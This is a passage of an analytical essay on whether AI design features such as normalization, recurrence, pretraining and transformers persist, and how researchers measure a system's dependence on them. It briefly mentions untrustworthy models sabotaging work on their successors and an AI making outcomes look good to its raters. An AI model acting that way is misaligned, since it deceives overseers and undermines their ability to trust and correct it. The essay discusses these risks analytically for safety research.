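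The cortex is good evidence that another algorithm is possible, but much weaker evidence that people will find it before language models become dangerous. Byrnes says he isn't arguing for the second claim in the essay. He also compares language models to PyTorch, a programming library, as one more helpful tool for the human researchers who will find the new paradigm. That comparison became harder to maintain in November 2026, when a proof found with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis, one of his examples of a problem that had resisted everyone. If AI can do mathematics at that level, it may well take a leading part in finding new learning algorithms too.

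### How new would the paradigm be?

In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, Alexander (2026) responds to people who dismiss AI risk on the grounds that AGI would require a new paradigm, and asks how much would have to be new. He lists landmarks from neural networks in the 1950s and the multilayer perceptron in 1967 to modern deep learning in 2010, the transformer in 2017, chatbots trained on human feedback in 2022 and chains of thought in 2024. He argues that AGI will very likely use neural networks, because the brain is one, and will probably use deep learning. Skeptics like LeCun usually say the field went wrong with the transformer.

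To estimate when a comparable advance might come, Alexander uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb on which the expected wait is as long as the time that has already passed. A formula that reproduces his figures is

$$P(\text{comparable advance within } t \text{ years}) = \frac{t}{a+t},$$

where $a$ is the number of years since the last one. For the transformer $a$ was 9, which gives an even chance within 9 years and a 25% chance within 3. For deep learning $a$ was 16, which gives a 25% chance within a little over 5 years. He thinks the real wait could be shorter, because the field has grown so much and AI is beginning to contribute to the research.

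The estimate is rough, since it uses nothing about AI except two dates. Safety researchers also face a different question from Alexander's. If a new paradigm may arrive within five years, AI risk stays urgent, but a method that works only on transformers looks like a worse investment. Alexander's list of landmarks is more reassuring than his estimate. Each landmark added to the earlier ones, and today's models still contain the neural networks of the 1950s. A comparable advance could therefore arrive without removing the features a given method needs.

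He also suggests that today's designs will be stable for now, because companies have little reason to risk an unproven one while larger language models keep getting better. If progress stopped, they would try the alternatives already available, and whichever worked would start at about the level language models had reached. On this account, we should start worrying about whether a feature will last when making models larger stops improving them. Byrnes disagrees here too, because he expects the new paradigm to come from people experimenting with small models, whatever the large companies are doing.

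Even a real break from language models would not waste all the work on them. Developers could test any system that acts for dangerous capabilities or deceptive behavior, whatever is inside it. Many experimental designs would also carry over. For example, researchers now train models to misbehave in some narrow way and study how the misbehavior spreads. They could do the same with a different kind of learner, though they might get different results. Interpretability methods that break a network's activity into components, only a few of which are active at a time, could also transfer, because any general system will need only a small part of its knowledge for a given task. Google DeepMind's broad definition of the paradigm, as learning and search with growing resources, is consistent with this, since most of the company's plans require a learned system but not specifically a language model.

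Language models will also probably help to build their successors, so aligning them affects later systems. Developers can use trustworthy models to monitor the new systems, but untrustworthy ones may sabotage the work.

The transfer argument is weakest where systems generalize differently. A questionnaire that reliably identifies flattery in language models might predict nothing about another kind of AI, so researchers could repeat an old experiment perfectly and still draw the wrong conclusion. The argument therefore depends on the idea that different systems trained on data about the same world develop similar internal concepts. Methods that rely on reading a chain of thought clearly won't transfer to systems that don't write one.

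### Hardware and habit

Others doubt that merit decides which technologies last. Sara Hooker, a computer scientist, argued in *The Hardware Lottery* (2020) that a research idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software rather than because it is better than its rivals. Neural networks benefited in this way from graphics processors, which manufacturers had designed for video games. In her example, an image-recognition system used 16,000 ordinary processor cores in 2012, and a year later researchers did the same task with two processor cores and four graphics processors.

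As chips become more specialized, ideas that don't fit them become more expensive to try. A promising design may run so slowly on existing hardware that nobody trains it at a useful size, which leaves no results to persuade a manufacturer to support it. The established design's advantage keeps growing, even if nobody has shown that it was the best one available.

This creates a problem for measuring dependence by building a system with and without a feature on the same fixed budget, because the budget pays for time on particular chips. If engineers designed those chips around the feature, the system without it gets less useful computation for the same money and scores worse, so part of the measured loss comes from the hardware. The forecast may still be right while the hardware stays the same, but a new generation of chips could change the result.

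The economist Paul David made the classic case for habit in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985). He argued that QWERTY, the usual English keyboard layout, survived because typists' skills had to match employers' machines, each new user made the layout more attractive to others, and training could not easily be transferred to another layout. Under these conditions, early and partly accidental choices could lock in an inferior standard. David cited wartime US Navy experiments in which retraining typists on a rival layout, patented by August Dvorak, paid for itself within ten days of full-time work.

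In *The Fable of the Keys* (1990), Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis re-examined the evidence for the Dvorak keyboard. They found the Navy study poorly designed, and reported a claim that Dvorak had conducted it himself. In a more careful government study from 1956, typists needed more than 25 days of training, at four hours a day, just to regain their old speed on the Dvorak keyboard. After that, they improved less with practice than a matched group using QWERTY. If the Dvorak keyboard was never much better, QWERTY's survival isn't an example of a serious error that the market couldn't correct.

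In later work, Liebowitz and Margolis distinguished three things people call path dependence. History may decide between two equally good options, which does no harm. People may choose what looks best at the time and regret it once they know more. The interesting claim is that people stay with an option they know to be worse, even when switching would be worth the cost. Liebowitz and Margolis thought this was rare, because anyone who can organize the switch stands to profit from it.

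Their reply limits how much habit can explain in AI. Changing keyboard layouts requires millions of typists and employers to switch together, while an AI company can change the inside of its next model on its own. Habit should therefore protect an internal feature only while the gain from replacing it is small compared with the cost of switching. It should protect a feature for longer if outsiders also depend on it, as they do on a text interface. The reply weakens Hooker's argument less than David's, because a company that can redesign its model may still have to wait years for suitable chips.

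### What growing computation favors

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, was more optimistic. He argued in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that general methods that use growing computation have repeatedly beaten methods that build in human knowledge. Built-in knowledge helps at first and satisfies the researchers who put it there, but its benefit levels off, and it can get in the way. Search and learning keep improving as computation gets cheaper. Sutton was advising AI researchers, but his lesson also works as a forecasting rule: the methods that last are the ones that improve most with more computation.

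This rule can contradict the dependence rule even when both use the same measurements. Suppose, with invented numbers, that removing a hand-designed component lowers a model's test score by 10 points at today's training budget, 4 points at ten times the budget and 1 point at a hundred times. A forecaster who looks only at today's models concludes that capability depends on the component, while one who follows Sutton notices the trend and expects the component to disappear. Removing another component might lower the score by 1 point today and 10 points later. For forecasts several years ahead, the trend is probably the better guide, although forecasters have to measure it over a wide range of budgets before extrapolating.

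Sutton's rule has mixed implications for whether readable reasoning will last. A chain of thought lets a model spend more computation on a hard problem, which should help it last. But the requirement that people can read it is a human preference about how the model should think, and the rule suggests that learning will do better without such constraints. The rule also needs Hooker's qualification that how well a method uses computation depends on the chips it runs on. And "search and learning" is so broad that it rules out few of the designs alignment researchers have to choose between.

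### Where the four views differ

Much of the disagreement comes down to five questions, on most of which researchers can collect evidence before the outcome is known.

| Question | How the views divide | Evidence that would bear on it |
|---|---|---|
| Can a safety method do without a forecast of AI's design? | ARC aims at estimators for any architecture; the dependence rule assumes that useful methods must exploit particular features | A complete explanation of a small trained network, by a method whose cost grows no faster than the cost of training |
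| How much will AI change before it becomes very dangerous? | Christiano expects modest changes; LeCun and Byrnes expect a different kind of learner | A system other than a language model that matches the best language models on long, open-ended projects, especially with far less computation |
| Do findings about language models carry over? | Ruthenis expected very little to; the transfer argument says that most methods would, apart from reading chains of thought | Repeats of the same evaluations and interpretability experiments on capable systems trained with little human text |
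| Does dependence today predict dependence later? | The dependence rule starts from the present loss of capability; Sutton's rule looks at how a method improves with computation | Removal experiments at several training budgets and on several generations of models |
| Does capability outweigh hardware and habit? | The dependence rule says that it usually does; Hooker and David give reasons why it may not | Comparisons of rival designs on different chips, and past cases in which developers kept a dispensable feature or replaced an essential one |

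Byrnes's forecast is the hardest to test in time. He predicts that the new paradigm will look irrelevant until shortly before it overtakes everything else, so a lack of visible progress outside language models is only weak evidence against his view. The easiest question to test is whether capabilities that depend on a feature now will still depend on it later, because researchers can already train models of different sizes with and without that feature.

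## How dependence on a feature is measured

The most direct way to find out whether a system depends on a feature is to remove it. Researchers can also replace it with something else, compare designs at several sizes, or try to prove that no system of a given kind could do the task without it. These methods can produce different results for the same feature because each is prone to different errors.

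### Removal

The result of a removal test depends heavily on whether the system gets a chance to adapt. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, removed pixels from photographs, but the same reasoning applies to removing parts from a network. Their image classifier identified 76.68% of test pictures correctly. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each picture with an average color, its accuracy fell to 0.5%. New classifiers trained from scratch on pictures damaged in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the original drop therefore came from testing the classifier on a kind of picture it had never seen, and much less came from the lost information.

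The parts of a finished network have also adapted to each other. Nearly all transformers use layer normalization, which rescales the vector at each position before the next computation. It turns each number $x$ in the vector into

$$\gamma\,\frac{x-\mu}{\sigma}+\beta,$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the numbers in that vector, and $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, removed this operation from GPT-2, an early family of OpenAI models. Removing it everywhere at once ruined the model. They then went through the network one place at a time, replacing $\sigma$ with a fixed number and training the model briefly before the next removal. In the largest GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, this raised the loss on ordinary web text by only about 0.03. Someone who had stopped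 after the first experiment would have concluded that GPT-2 can't work without normalization.

The slower method also left the model far too confident on a very small number of passages in a broader collection of text. These passages raised its average loss to 130, compared with 2.4 for the original model, but its median loss barely changed. A removal test can therefore miss rare failures if the test text is too similar to the training text.

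Removing a feature after training doesn't show that developers could have trained the model without it. *TrimBERT* (2022) reports that training broke down when BERT, a Google language model from 2018, lacked the normalization that follows each attention unit. Removing only the normalization that follows each feedforward unit raised accuracy after fine-tuning. So $L$, the capability lost on removal, depends on where in the network the normalization sits and on whether the model needs it to learn or only to run. For forecasting, training from scratch is usually the more relevant test, since that is how developers build new designs.

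Retraining can instead understate how much a model depends on a feature. *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* (2025) points out that a retrained model learns to use whatever information is left, so its accuracy can be surprisingly high even if the original model relied on what researchers removed. This is clearest when components are redundant. A model might, for example, score 80 with components A and B, 79 with only one of them, and 50 with neither. Testing one component at a time would make both look unimportant, although the model depends heavily on having at least one. A safety method that requires A specifically would still be a poor bet, because developers could drop A and keep B.

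Because improvements interact, testing them separately can also overstate their combined effect. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) measured how much training computation various improvements save. Multiplying the separate savings predicted a 21.7-fold gain over an older kind of network, but all the improvements together gave only a 7.9-fold gain.

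### Replacement

Removing a feature measures how much a system needs the feature's function. To test whether the system needs that particular feature to perform it, researchers swap in the best substitute they can find and train both versions with the same amount of computation.

The two results can be far apart, as they are for normalization. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers without Normalization*, noticed that normalization layers keep most values roughly in proportion and squash the extreme ones, so plotting output against input often gives an S-shaped curve. They replaced each layer's rescaling with $\tanh(\alpha x)$, which has the same shape and one learned number, $\alpha$, and doesn't require computing a mean or standard deviation. They trained LLaMA models of 7, 13, 34 and 70 billion parameters both ways, on 200 billion tokens each. The substitute's loss was 0.01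 higher at the two smaller sizes and equal to two decimals at the two larger ones. Average scores on 15 tasks were the same at every size. The networks apparently needed some way to limit extreme values, and computing statistics for every vector was just one method of doing that.

An invented example puts such a result into numbers. A developer trains three versions of a model on the same budget.

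| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| With the feature | 80 |
| Without it, everything else retuned | 55 |
| With the best substitute | 79 |

The removal test gives $L = 80 - 55 = 25$, so the feature looks load-bearing. The substitute recovers 24 of those 25 points, so $R = 24/25 = 0.96$, and the replacement test finds a loss of only

$$(1-R)L = 0.04 \times 25 = 1.$$

The developer will switch once the substitute's other benefits are worth more than 1 point plus the switching cost, so the original mechanism could easily disappear even though capability depends on its function.

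Researchers can disagree about which test they have run. Some have tried to do without normalization by choosing the network's starting weights more carefully, which could count either as retuning or as a substitute. In the example, calling the third version "retuned" would change $L$ from 25 to 1 and $R$ from 0.96 to 0. The product $(1-R)L$ would still be 1, so the forecast of what the developer will do wouldn't change. But a forecaster who looks only at $L$ would reach the opposite conclusion, so they should decide beforehand what counts as retuning.

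A failed replacement is weaker evidence than a successful one, because a better substitute may turn up later. The best-known collection of failures comes from Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021), in *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* They retested dozens of published changes to the transformer on a 223-million-parameter model, keeping the training settings and either the parameter count or the computation roughly the same. They pretrained each version on about 34 billion tokens, then tested it on language understanding, summarization and question answering. They also trained each version, without pretraining, to translate English into German.

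Few changes helped, and most of those that did were minor, made the model bigger or slower, or came from the same codebase the researchers were using. The researchers asked the creators of 12 techniques to check the new implementations, and all six who replied confirmed they were correct. Rezero and Fixup, two methods that do without normalization, ended with losses of 1.939 and 2.067, worse than the standard model's 1.838. In 2021 these results were reasonable evidence that normalization was essential. Four years later the $\tanh$ substitute matched normalization, and *Stronger Normalization-Free Transformers* (2025) reported another function that did better than both in image, speech and DNA tasks.

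Established designs also benefit from years of tuning. Narang and colleagues tried to improve one of the designs that had failed, the Universal Transformer, which applies the same layer repeatedly. With standard settings, its loss early in training was 2.40, compared with 2.182 for the ordinary transformer. Two of the 25 other configurations they tried lowered the loss, the better one to 2.265. That improvement came from slightly enlarging the model and reducing the number of repetitions from 16 to 2.

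Later results were more favorable to models that pass their internal state through the same layers more than once before producing a token, now usually called looped transformers. Whether they beat ordinary transformers has depended on what researchers held equal. Running a layer twice takes about as much computation as running two different layers, but requires storing only half as many parameters. Researchers who matched parameters gave the looped model extra computation, and it often did better. Schwethelm and colleagues matched computation, which left the looped model with fewer parameters, and it did worse. They estimated that $r$ passes through a block were worth about $r^{0.46}$ different blocks, so two passes were worth about 1.4 different blocks.

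Equal compute alone doesn't make a test fair. *SMELT* (2026) reports a comparison that closely matched computation per token, total parameters and the memory needed for earlier tokens. The researchers used mixture-of-experts models, which store many alternative feedforward units, called experts, and use only a few for each token, so adding parameters takes little extra computation. They ran the middle half of the layers twice, made the vectors narrower to offset the extra computation, and added experts to replace the lost parameters. In one pair of models, the looped version had 1,056 numbers per vector instead of 1,280, and 288 experts per layer instead of 192. With up to 54 billion parameters, the looped models needed an estimated 6.8% to 18.0% less training computation to reach the same loss as the models without looping.

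The choice of score matters too. In *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise with 19 newer changes. They first trained the same 1.2-billion-parameter baseline three times with different random seeds, and its average accuracy on 12 benchmarks was 48.20%, 48.15% and 48.53%. They considered gains below about half a point indistinguishable from this noise. Testing 19 changes at the usual 5% threshold would also give a $1-0.95^{19}$, or 62%, chance of at least one false alarm if the tests were independent. After they corrected for this, only two changes were clear improvements. Another change, which replaced the usual way of computing attention weights with a sigmoid function, lowered accuracy by 16 points but raised the loss by only 2.4%, so it would have seemed nearly harmless to anyone who measured loss alone.

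### Scale

A removal or replacement test covers only one model size, so Zhao and colleagues retrained some of their models with 3 billion parameters. One of the two changes that had clearly improved the smaller models failed to train with any of the three random seeds. The seven other promising changes they retested still helped, but their ranking changed, and the best at the smaller size came sixth. The new ranking is uncertain because there were so few runs. Whether a change helps or hurts seems to carry over between model sizes more reliably than how much it does so.

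*Mixture-of-Recursions* (Bae, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested a looped transformer in which a small learned router decides whether each token passes through the shared layers once, twice or three times. The looped model has roughly a third as many parameters as the ordinary transformer it is based on. Both kinds were trained at four sizes and on three compute budgets. The table shows the looped model's loss minus the ordinary model's, so a positive number means the ordinary transformer did better.

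| Training computation | 135M | 360M | 730M | 1.7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2\times10^{18}$ operations | +0.02 | −0.28 | −0.39 | −1.02 |
| $5\times10^{18}$ operations | +0.07 | −0.09 | −0.08 | −0.40 |
| $16.5\times10^{18}$ operations | +0.11 | +0.01 | +0.04 | −0.03 |

The ordinary transformer performed best at the smallest size on every budget, but its lead shrank or disappeared at larger sizes. Raschka notes that testing only the smallest model would have led to the opposite conclusion about looping.

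However, the table doesn't show that looped models outperform ordinary transformers as AI scales up. Down every column, the ordinary transformer gains on the looped one with more training. The large looped leads in the top row come from models that had barely been trained. The ordinary 1.7B model had trained on only 0.6 billion tokens, and the looped one on 0.8 billion, because skipping some computation let it process more text on the same budget. A developer would choose the best model size for each budget. On that comparison, the ordinary transformer is ahead on the smallest budget (3.09 against 3.10), behind on the middle one (2.95 against 2.92) and ahead again on the largest (2.70 against 2.74). These results show no consistent trend, and three budgets are too few to extrapolate from.

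A useful way to express such trends is the compute-equivalent gain. If an old method needs computation $C$ to reach some performance and a new one needs only $C/f(C)$, then $f(C)$ is the gain. Suppose that the part of the loss that training can still remove falls as $aC^{-\alpha}$ with the old method and as $a'C^{-\alpha'}$ with the new one. Setting the two losses equal gives

$$f(C) = \left(\frac{a}{a'}\right)^{1/\alpha'} C^{\,1-\alpha/\alpha'}.$$

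The new method saves the same factor at every scale if the exponents are the same, but if its exponent is larger, the saving grows with $C$, and a test on small models understates how much a large model depends on the method.

Gundlach and colleagues used this framework to test which past improvements depend on scale. They compared transformers with LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads text one token at a time and keeps a fixed-size memory. The transformer's advantage grew from about 8-fold at an easy target to 29-fold at a harder one. They also built a "retro" transformer without several post-2017 improvements. Its exponent was almost the same as a modern transformer's, so those improvements seem to save a roughly constant factor.

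They extrapolated to $1.3\times10^{22}$ operations, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023, and estimated a total gain of 3,360-fold over LSTMs. Switching to transformers contributed 352-fold, and a better balance between model size and training data contributed another 3.7-fold. Together, these two changes make up 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. On this evidence, developers would lose far more by returning to LSTMs today than small experiments suggest.

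That is a long extrapolation from models with fewer than 30 million parameters. It is also sensitive to tuning, since researchers have spent years learning to scale transformers and very little time on LSTMs. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts the main finding but suggests another explanation: researchers developed methods that work best at large scale because they were scaling up computation. If so, the trend partly reflects what they were looking for. If computation stopped growing, they might look for different methods, and features that now seem tied to scale could lose their advantage.

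### Proof

Experiments cover only the substitutes that someone has tried. A proof can rule out every system of a certain kind, including those nobody has built. A classic example concerns a network with a single layer, which takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and answers "yes" when

$$w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + b > 0.$$

No choice of $w_1$, $w_2$ and $b$ lets it compute whether exactly one input is 1. It would have to output "yes" for (1, 0) and (0, 1), so $w_1+b>0$ and $w_2+b>0$, and adding these gives $w_1+w_2+2b>0$. It would also have to output "no" for (0, 0) and (1, 1), so $b\le0$ and $w_1+w_2+b\le0$, and adding these gives $w_1+w_2+2b\le0$, which contradicts the first sum.

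More training data or better tuning can't get around this result, but adding a second layer can. So can giving the single layer the product $x_1x_2$ as a third input, with weights 1, 1 and −2 and $b=-0.5$. The proof shows only that the network needs some way to combine its inputs nonlinearly, and either change provides one. In general, a proof applies only to the class of systems it describes, so a forecaster has to ask whether developers could easily build a system outside that class, for instance by adding a small amount of what the proof shows is missing.

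Researchers have proved limits on networks with fixed-size memories and on transformers that answer without writing intermediate steps, though some of these results assume unproved conjectures about computation. Such proofs tend to concern exact answers on every possible input, whereas a commercial system can succeed by being right nearly all the time on the inputs people give it.

### What outsiders cannot measure

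Outsiders know least about the systems that matter most for safety. Two days before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, The Information reported that the model uses a looped design. Raschka thinks this is very likely, but OpenAI hasn't confirmed it, and outsiders can't check without the model's weights. Because they don't know whether Astra has ordinary, unlooped layers, they can't test how much it depends on them. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) notes that frontier companies may keep innovations in algorithms and data secret, and that some innovations may work only with a company's own combination of models, hardware and supporting software.

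Public experiments are also small. The 2023 budget in Gundlach and colleagues' extrapolation was nearly 800 times the largest budget Bae and colleagues used. The comparisons at 54 billion and 70 billion parameters are exceptions, and both involved researchers at large companies, ByteDance and Meta. The ByteDance models were trained on internal text, so outsiders can't repeat the experiment exactly. Most of these studies score models by loss or by short benchmark questions, which may be weak evidence of whether an agent needs a feature for a task lasting days.

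Open-weight models help outsiders measure dependence somewhat, because outsiders can delete parts of a model and retrain it briefly, as Baroni and colleagues did with GPT-2. But they can rarely afford to train a frontier-sized alternative from scratch. They can also see which features companies keep in their open-weight models. Those choices probably reflect private experiments, but using them to measure dependence would be circular, because dependence is supposed to predict which features survive.

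Companies can disclose something useful about a model without revealing its whole design. After the reports about Astra, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that the depth of computation in the company's current frontier models is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Raschka points out that this fits either a looped model or one with up to twice as many ordinary layers. But for someone who monitors written reasoning, the number of steps a model can compute between tokens may matter more than which design it uses. Pachocki's statement bounds that number relative to GPT-4's, although outsiders cannot verify it.

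## What the record shows

To check the dependence rule against past AI systems, we can look at whether later systems kept the features that researchers once judged essential. Several of the best-known ones did not last. Some had been essential only in combination with the other components of their day. In other cases, researchers mistook a mechanism for the function it performed, or were wrong about why a feature helped. Forecasters can also make the opposite mistake and underestimate how long a dispensable feature will last when replacing it isn't worth the effort.

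### Needed only with the other parts of the day

Before 2006, researchers had great difficulty training neural networks with many layers. That year, Hinton, Osindero and Teh got around the problem in *A Fast Learning Algorithm for Deep Belief Nets* by training one layer at a time. In methods of this kind, the bottom layer learns the main patterns in the data without using labels. The next layer learns the patterns in the bottom layer's output, and so on up the network. Researchers then fine-tune the whole network on labelled examples. Next-token pretraining also needs no labels, but it trains all the layers together.

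*Why Does Unsupervised Pre-training Help Deep Learning?* (Erhan, Bengio and colleagues, 2010) tested how much pretraining mattered. The researchers trained networks with one to five hidden layers to recognize handwritten digits, repeating the training from as many as 400 random starting points. Without pretraining, the error rate rose beyond two hidden layers, and the researchers could not train five-layer networks effectively. With pretraining, the error rate fell steadily up to four layers. They tuned settings such as layer size and learning rate for both kinds of network, so this was close to a proper removal test. They also distorted the original digits to produce a nearly endless supply of labelled examples, and the benefit of pretraining did not seem to shrink as the number of examples grew.

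However, their networks used sigmoid units, which squash each value into the range from 0 to 1. A network learns by passing a correction backward from its output, and each sigmoid multiplies that correction by its slope, which is never more than 1/4. Over five layers, the slopes alone shrink the correction by a factor of at least $4^5 = 1{,}024$. A rectified linear unit, or ReLU, outputs $\max(0,x)$ and has a slope of 1 for every positive input. *Deep Sparse Rectifier Neural Networks* (Glorot, Bordes and Bengio, 2011) found that deep networks of these units could reach their best performance without unsupervised pretraining if they had enough labelled data. The reversal came quickly, and Yoshua Bengio, who had helped make the case for pretraining in the earlier study, was also an author of this one.

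By 2013, researchers were getting state-of-the-art results from networks that started with random weights. *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (2013) attributes this to carefully scaled starting weights, better optimization methods and convolutional designs, although it also reviews evidence that pretraining still gave some advantage. *An Analysis of Unsupervised Pre-training in Light of Recent Advances* (Paine, Khorrami and colleagues, 2014) tested pretraining in networks with ReLUs, varying the number of labels in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. Pretraining raised accuracy by 4.09 points when there were 50 unlabelled images for every labelled one, but lowered it by 0.67 points when the numbers were equal.

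Erhan and colleagues made no obvious mistake. They retuned the components they had, but retuning could not give them components that hardly anyone was using yet. A measured $L$ holds for one generation of components, and it can fall sharply when a new activation function or a larger dataset arrives, even if nobody has invented a direct substitute for the feature.

Whether a bet succeeded also depends on how the forecaster described it. Someone who bet on layer-by-layer training in 2010 lost. A bet on learning from unlabelled data would have looked wrong for several years, but it turned out to be right when that approach returned at the center of language modelling, where unlabelled text is far more plentiful than labelled examples.

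Convolution in computer vision is a less complete case. A convolutional layer applies the same small filter to every neighborhood of an image. This builds in two assumptions, that nearby pixels belong together and that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears. Convolutional networks led image recognition for most of the 2010s. The Vision Transformer of 2020 largely did without these assumptions. It cut an image into patches, treated the patches like tokens and used attention to combine them. It performed worse than convolutional networks when trained on smaller datasets but overtook them when trained on larger ones. The likely reason is that built-in assumptions save a network from having to learn them from data, which helps less when data are plentiful.

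ConvNeXt, introduced in 2022 in response, was a convolutional network that adopted newer design choices, many of them from transformers. When Zhu and colleagues trained both designs on ImageNet-1K, a standard set of labelled photographs, ConvNeXt identified 83.7% of test images correctly at the smaller of two sizes and 84.3% at the larger, compared with 82.3% and 83.1% for the Vision Transformer. They followed each design's own training recipe and did not set out to compare the two, so gaps of just over a point are weak evidence that ConvNeXt is better. Still, the transformer's early lead probably came partly from newer methods that a convolutional network could also use. A forecaster who had called convolution essential in 2019 would have been wrong about the largest systems of the next few years, but developers had good reasons to keep using it.

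### Mechanisms mistaken for functions

In 2016 the evidence for recurrent networks, such as LSTMs, which process text one word at a time, looked very strong. In *Exploring the Limits of Language Modeling*, Jozefowicz, Vinyals and colleagues (2016) trained LSTMs on a benchmark of about 0.8 billion words. They reported perplexity, which is $e^{\bar\ell}$, where $\bar\ell$ is the average loss per word. A perplexity of 30 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 30 equally likely words. Their best single model lowered the record perplexity from 51.3 to 30.0 (a fall in loss from 3.94 to 3.40), with a twentieth as many parameters as the previous best model.

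The earlier systems that recurrent networks beat relied heavily on counts of short word sequences. The result showed that language models gain a great deal from long-range context, but not that a network has to carry that context forward one word at a time.

Sixteen months later, in *Attention Is All You Need*, Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) introduced the transformer, which uses attention without a recurrent network. They called recurrent networks "firmly established" as the state of the art, and noted that researchers had nearly always added attention to a recurrent network. Shazeer had also co-written the paper that made the strongest case for recurrence.

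Recurrent networks processed words in sequence, which carried information from earlier words to later ones and captured their order. The transformer instead used attention to move information, and it represented order by adding to each token's vector a pattern of numbers that depended on the token's position.

This separation lets attention process all the positions in a training text at once, whereas a recurrent network needs $n$ successive steps to process $n$ words. Attention also passes information between two distant words in a single operation, while a recurrent network may need up to $n$. Vaswani and colleagues tested the design on translation, scoring it with BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations. From English to German, their smaller model scored 27.3 and took about a seventh as much computation to train as an earlier recurrent system from Google, which scored 24.6.

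In terms of the inequality, researchers had good evidence that $L$ was large but little idea of $R$ or $B$, because nobody had built the substitute. They might not have learned much from a cautious replacement test either. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the transformer's advantage over LSTMs was already about 77-fold at 2017 computing budgets, but small experiments would have shown much less of it. The benefit also depended on hardware, because graphics processors are good at doing many calculations at once but offer little advantage for a process that has to run in sequence. Recurrence has since returned in some newer designs, including linear attention and looped transformers.

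Alignment research has a case of its own. In March 2018 Christiano described a possible design for a powerful and perhaps unaligned AI, as a benchmark that a safe system would have to match. It had three parts, which developers would train in parallel:

- a policy for choosing actions, improved by searching through possible sequences of actions, as in DeepMind's game-playing program AlphaZero
- a model that predicted what the AI would observe
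- a reward function, trained on people's scores for predicted sequences of actions and observations

The general-purpose systems that followed were language models, which typically choose each token without a tree search or a separate model of the environment. Tree search was one way to plan ahead. A language model can do some of its planning in written reasoning instead.

Christiano wanted a definite algorithm to think about and kept several such benchmarks in mind, so this is hardly a failed prediction. It is more useful as a test of which parts of a safety analysis still apply when the design changes. The reward function carried over, since developers trained InstructGPT and its successors on human judgments. So did his concern that an AI might just make things look good to its raters, which would apply to almost any system that learns from human ratings. He also worried that a search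 over action sequences would actively turn up plans that people couldn't detect. That worry applies less directly to these models, because it depended on the search.

Christiano also guessed wrong about which part mattered. He suggested training the predictive model to give high probability to the sequences that actually occurred, but said this wasn't a good way to train it and wasn't central to his point. Much the same objective, applied to human text instead of an agent's experience, became the basis of the field.

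### The wrong explanation

Batch normalization shows that researchers can be right that a feature helps and wrong about the reason. Ioffe and Szegedy introduced it in 2015. During training, a network processes examples in batches, and batch normalization rescales each of a layer's internal values to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 across the batch. Networks with this step trained faster and more reliably, and by 2018 most deep learning models used it.

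The accepted explanation for why batch normalization helped was that it reduced "internal covariate shift". Whenever training adjusts the early layers, the distribution of inputs to the later layers changes, and the later layers have to adapt again. Batch normalization supposedly kept those inputs stable.

Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2018), in *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?*, tested whether batch normalization helps by stabilizing the inputs to each layer. They trained an image classifier with batch normalization and added random noise after each normalization, with a mean and spread that changed at every training step. This made the later layers' inputs less stable than in a network without normalization. The noisy network still trained almost as well as the one with ordinary batch normalization, and much better than the one without any. When the researchers added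 the same amount of noise to the network without normalization, it failed to train.

They also tried a broader definition of the shift. For each layer, they computed the gradient $G$, which determines how training changes that layer's weights, and then the gradient $G'$ for the same layer after all the earlier layers had taken their training step. The difference $\lVert G-G'\rVert$ was often at least as large in networks with batch normalization as in networks without it, though it should have been smaller if batch normalization worked by reducing the shift.

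Santurkar and colleagues proposed that batch normalization makes the loss change more smoothly as the weights change. The gradient then stays reliable over a longer distance, so training can take larger steps. Other ways of rescaling a layer's values had a similar effect and worked about as well, including some that made the distributions of those values less stable. A forecaster who believed the original explanation, that batch normalization works by stabilizing the layers' inputs, would have expected any successor to do the same and would have dismissed substitutes that worked.

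Transformers used layer normalization from the start, which doesn't depend on the rest of the batch. The leading architecture therefore stopped using batch normalization but still used normalization. The $\tanh$ substitute of 2025 then made normalization itself look replaceable, and experiments in *Stronger Normalization-Free Transformers* support the idea that normalization's function is to limit extreme values. The paper replaced each normalization layer in an image transformer with a simple function of one number at a time. Training failed when that function was a straight line. Cutting off the same line at any of six limits gave accuracies between 82.0% and 82.2%, close to the 82.3% of layer normalization. Some functions with no upper limit also worked, as long as they grew slowly.

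It is too early to say that normalization has been replaced. Byun, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Bounded Hyperbolic Tangent*, still call layer normalization the de facto choice for large language models, and describe the $\tanh$ substitute as fragile in deep networks. *When Does Removing LayerNorm Help?* (2026) reports that whether the substitute helps depends on the amount of training data. In a model with 64 million parameters and only a million training tokens, the substitute lowered the loss on new text from 9.38 to 6.82, because it kept the model from memorizing its training data. With 118 million tokens, it raised the loss from 3.63 to 4.31. Zhu and colleagues saw no such increase in their much larger models, which were trained on far more data, but they had tuned the starting value of $\alpha$ for each size, and they report that language models are sensitive to it.

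The gains from switching are also modest. Zhu and colleagues found that the substitute cut training time for a 7-billion-parameter model by 8.2%. Byun and colleagues' alternative, which still computes some statistics, trained 1.6% faster than the normalization it replaced. A company might reasonably decline to risk an expensive training run for gains of this size.

### A convenience that lasted

Adam, an optimizer from 2015, has lasted longer than its measured contribution would suggest. An optimizer is the procedure that turns gradients into changes to a network's weights. For every weight, Adam keeps a running average $m$ of the gradient and a running average $v$ of its square, and then changes the weight by

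$$-\eta\,\frac{\hat m}{\sqrt{\hat v}+\epsilon}.$$

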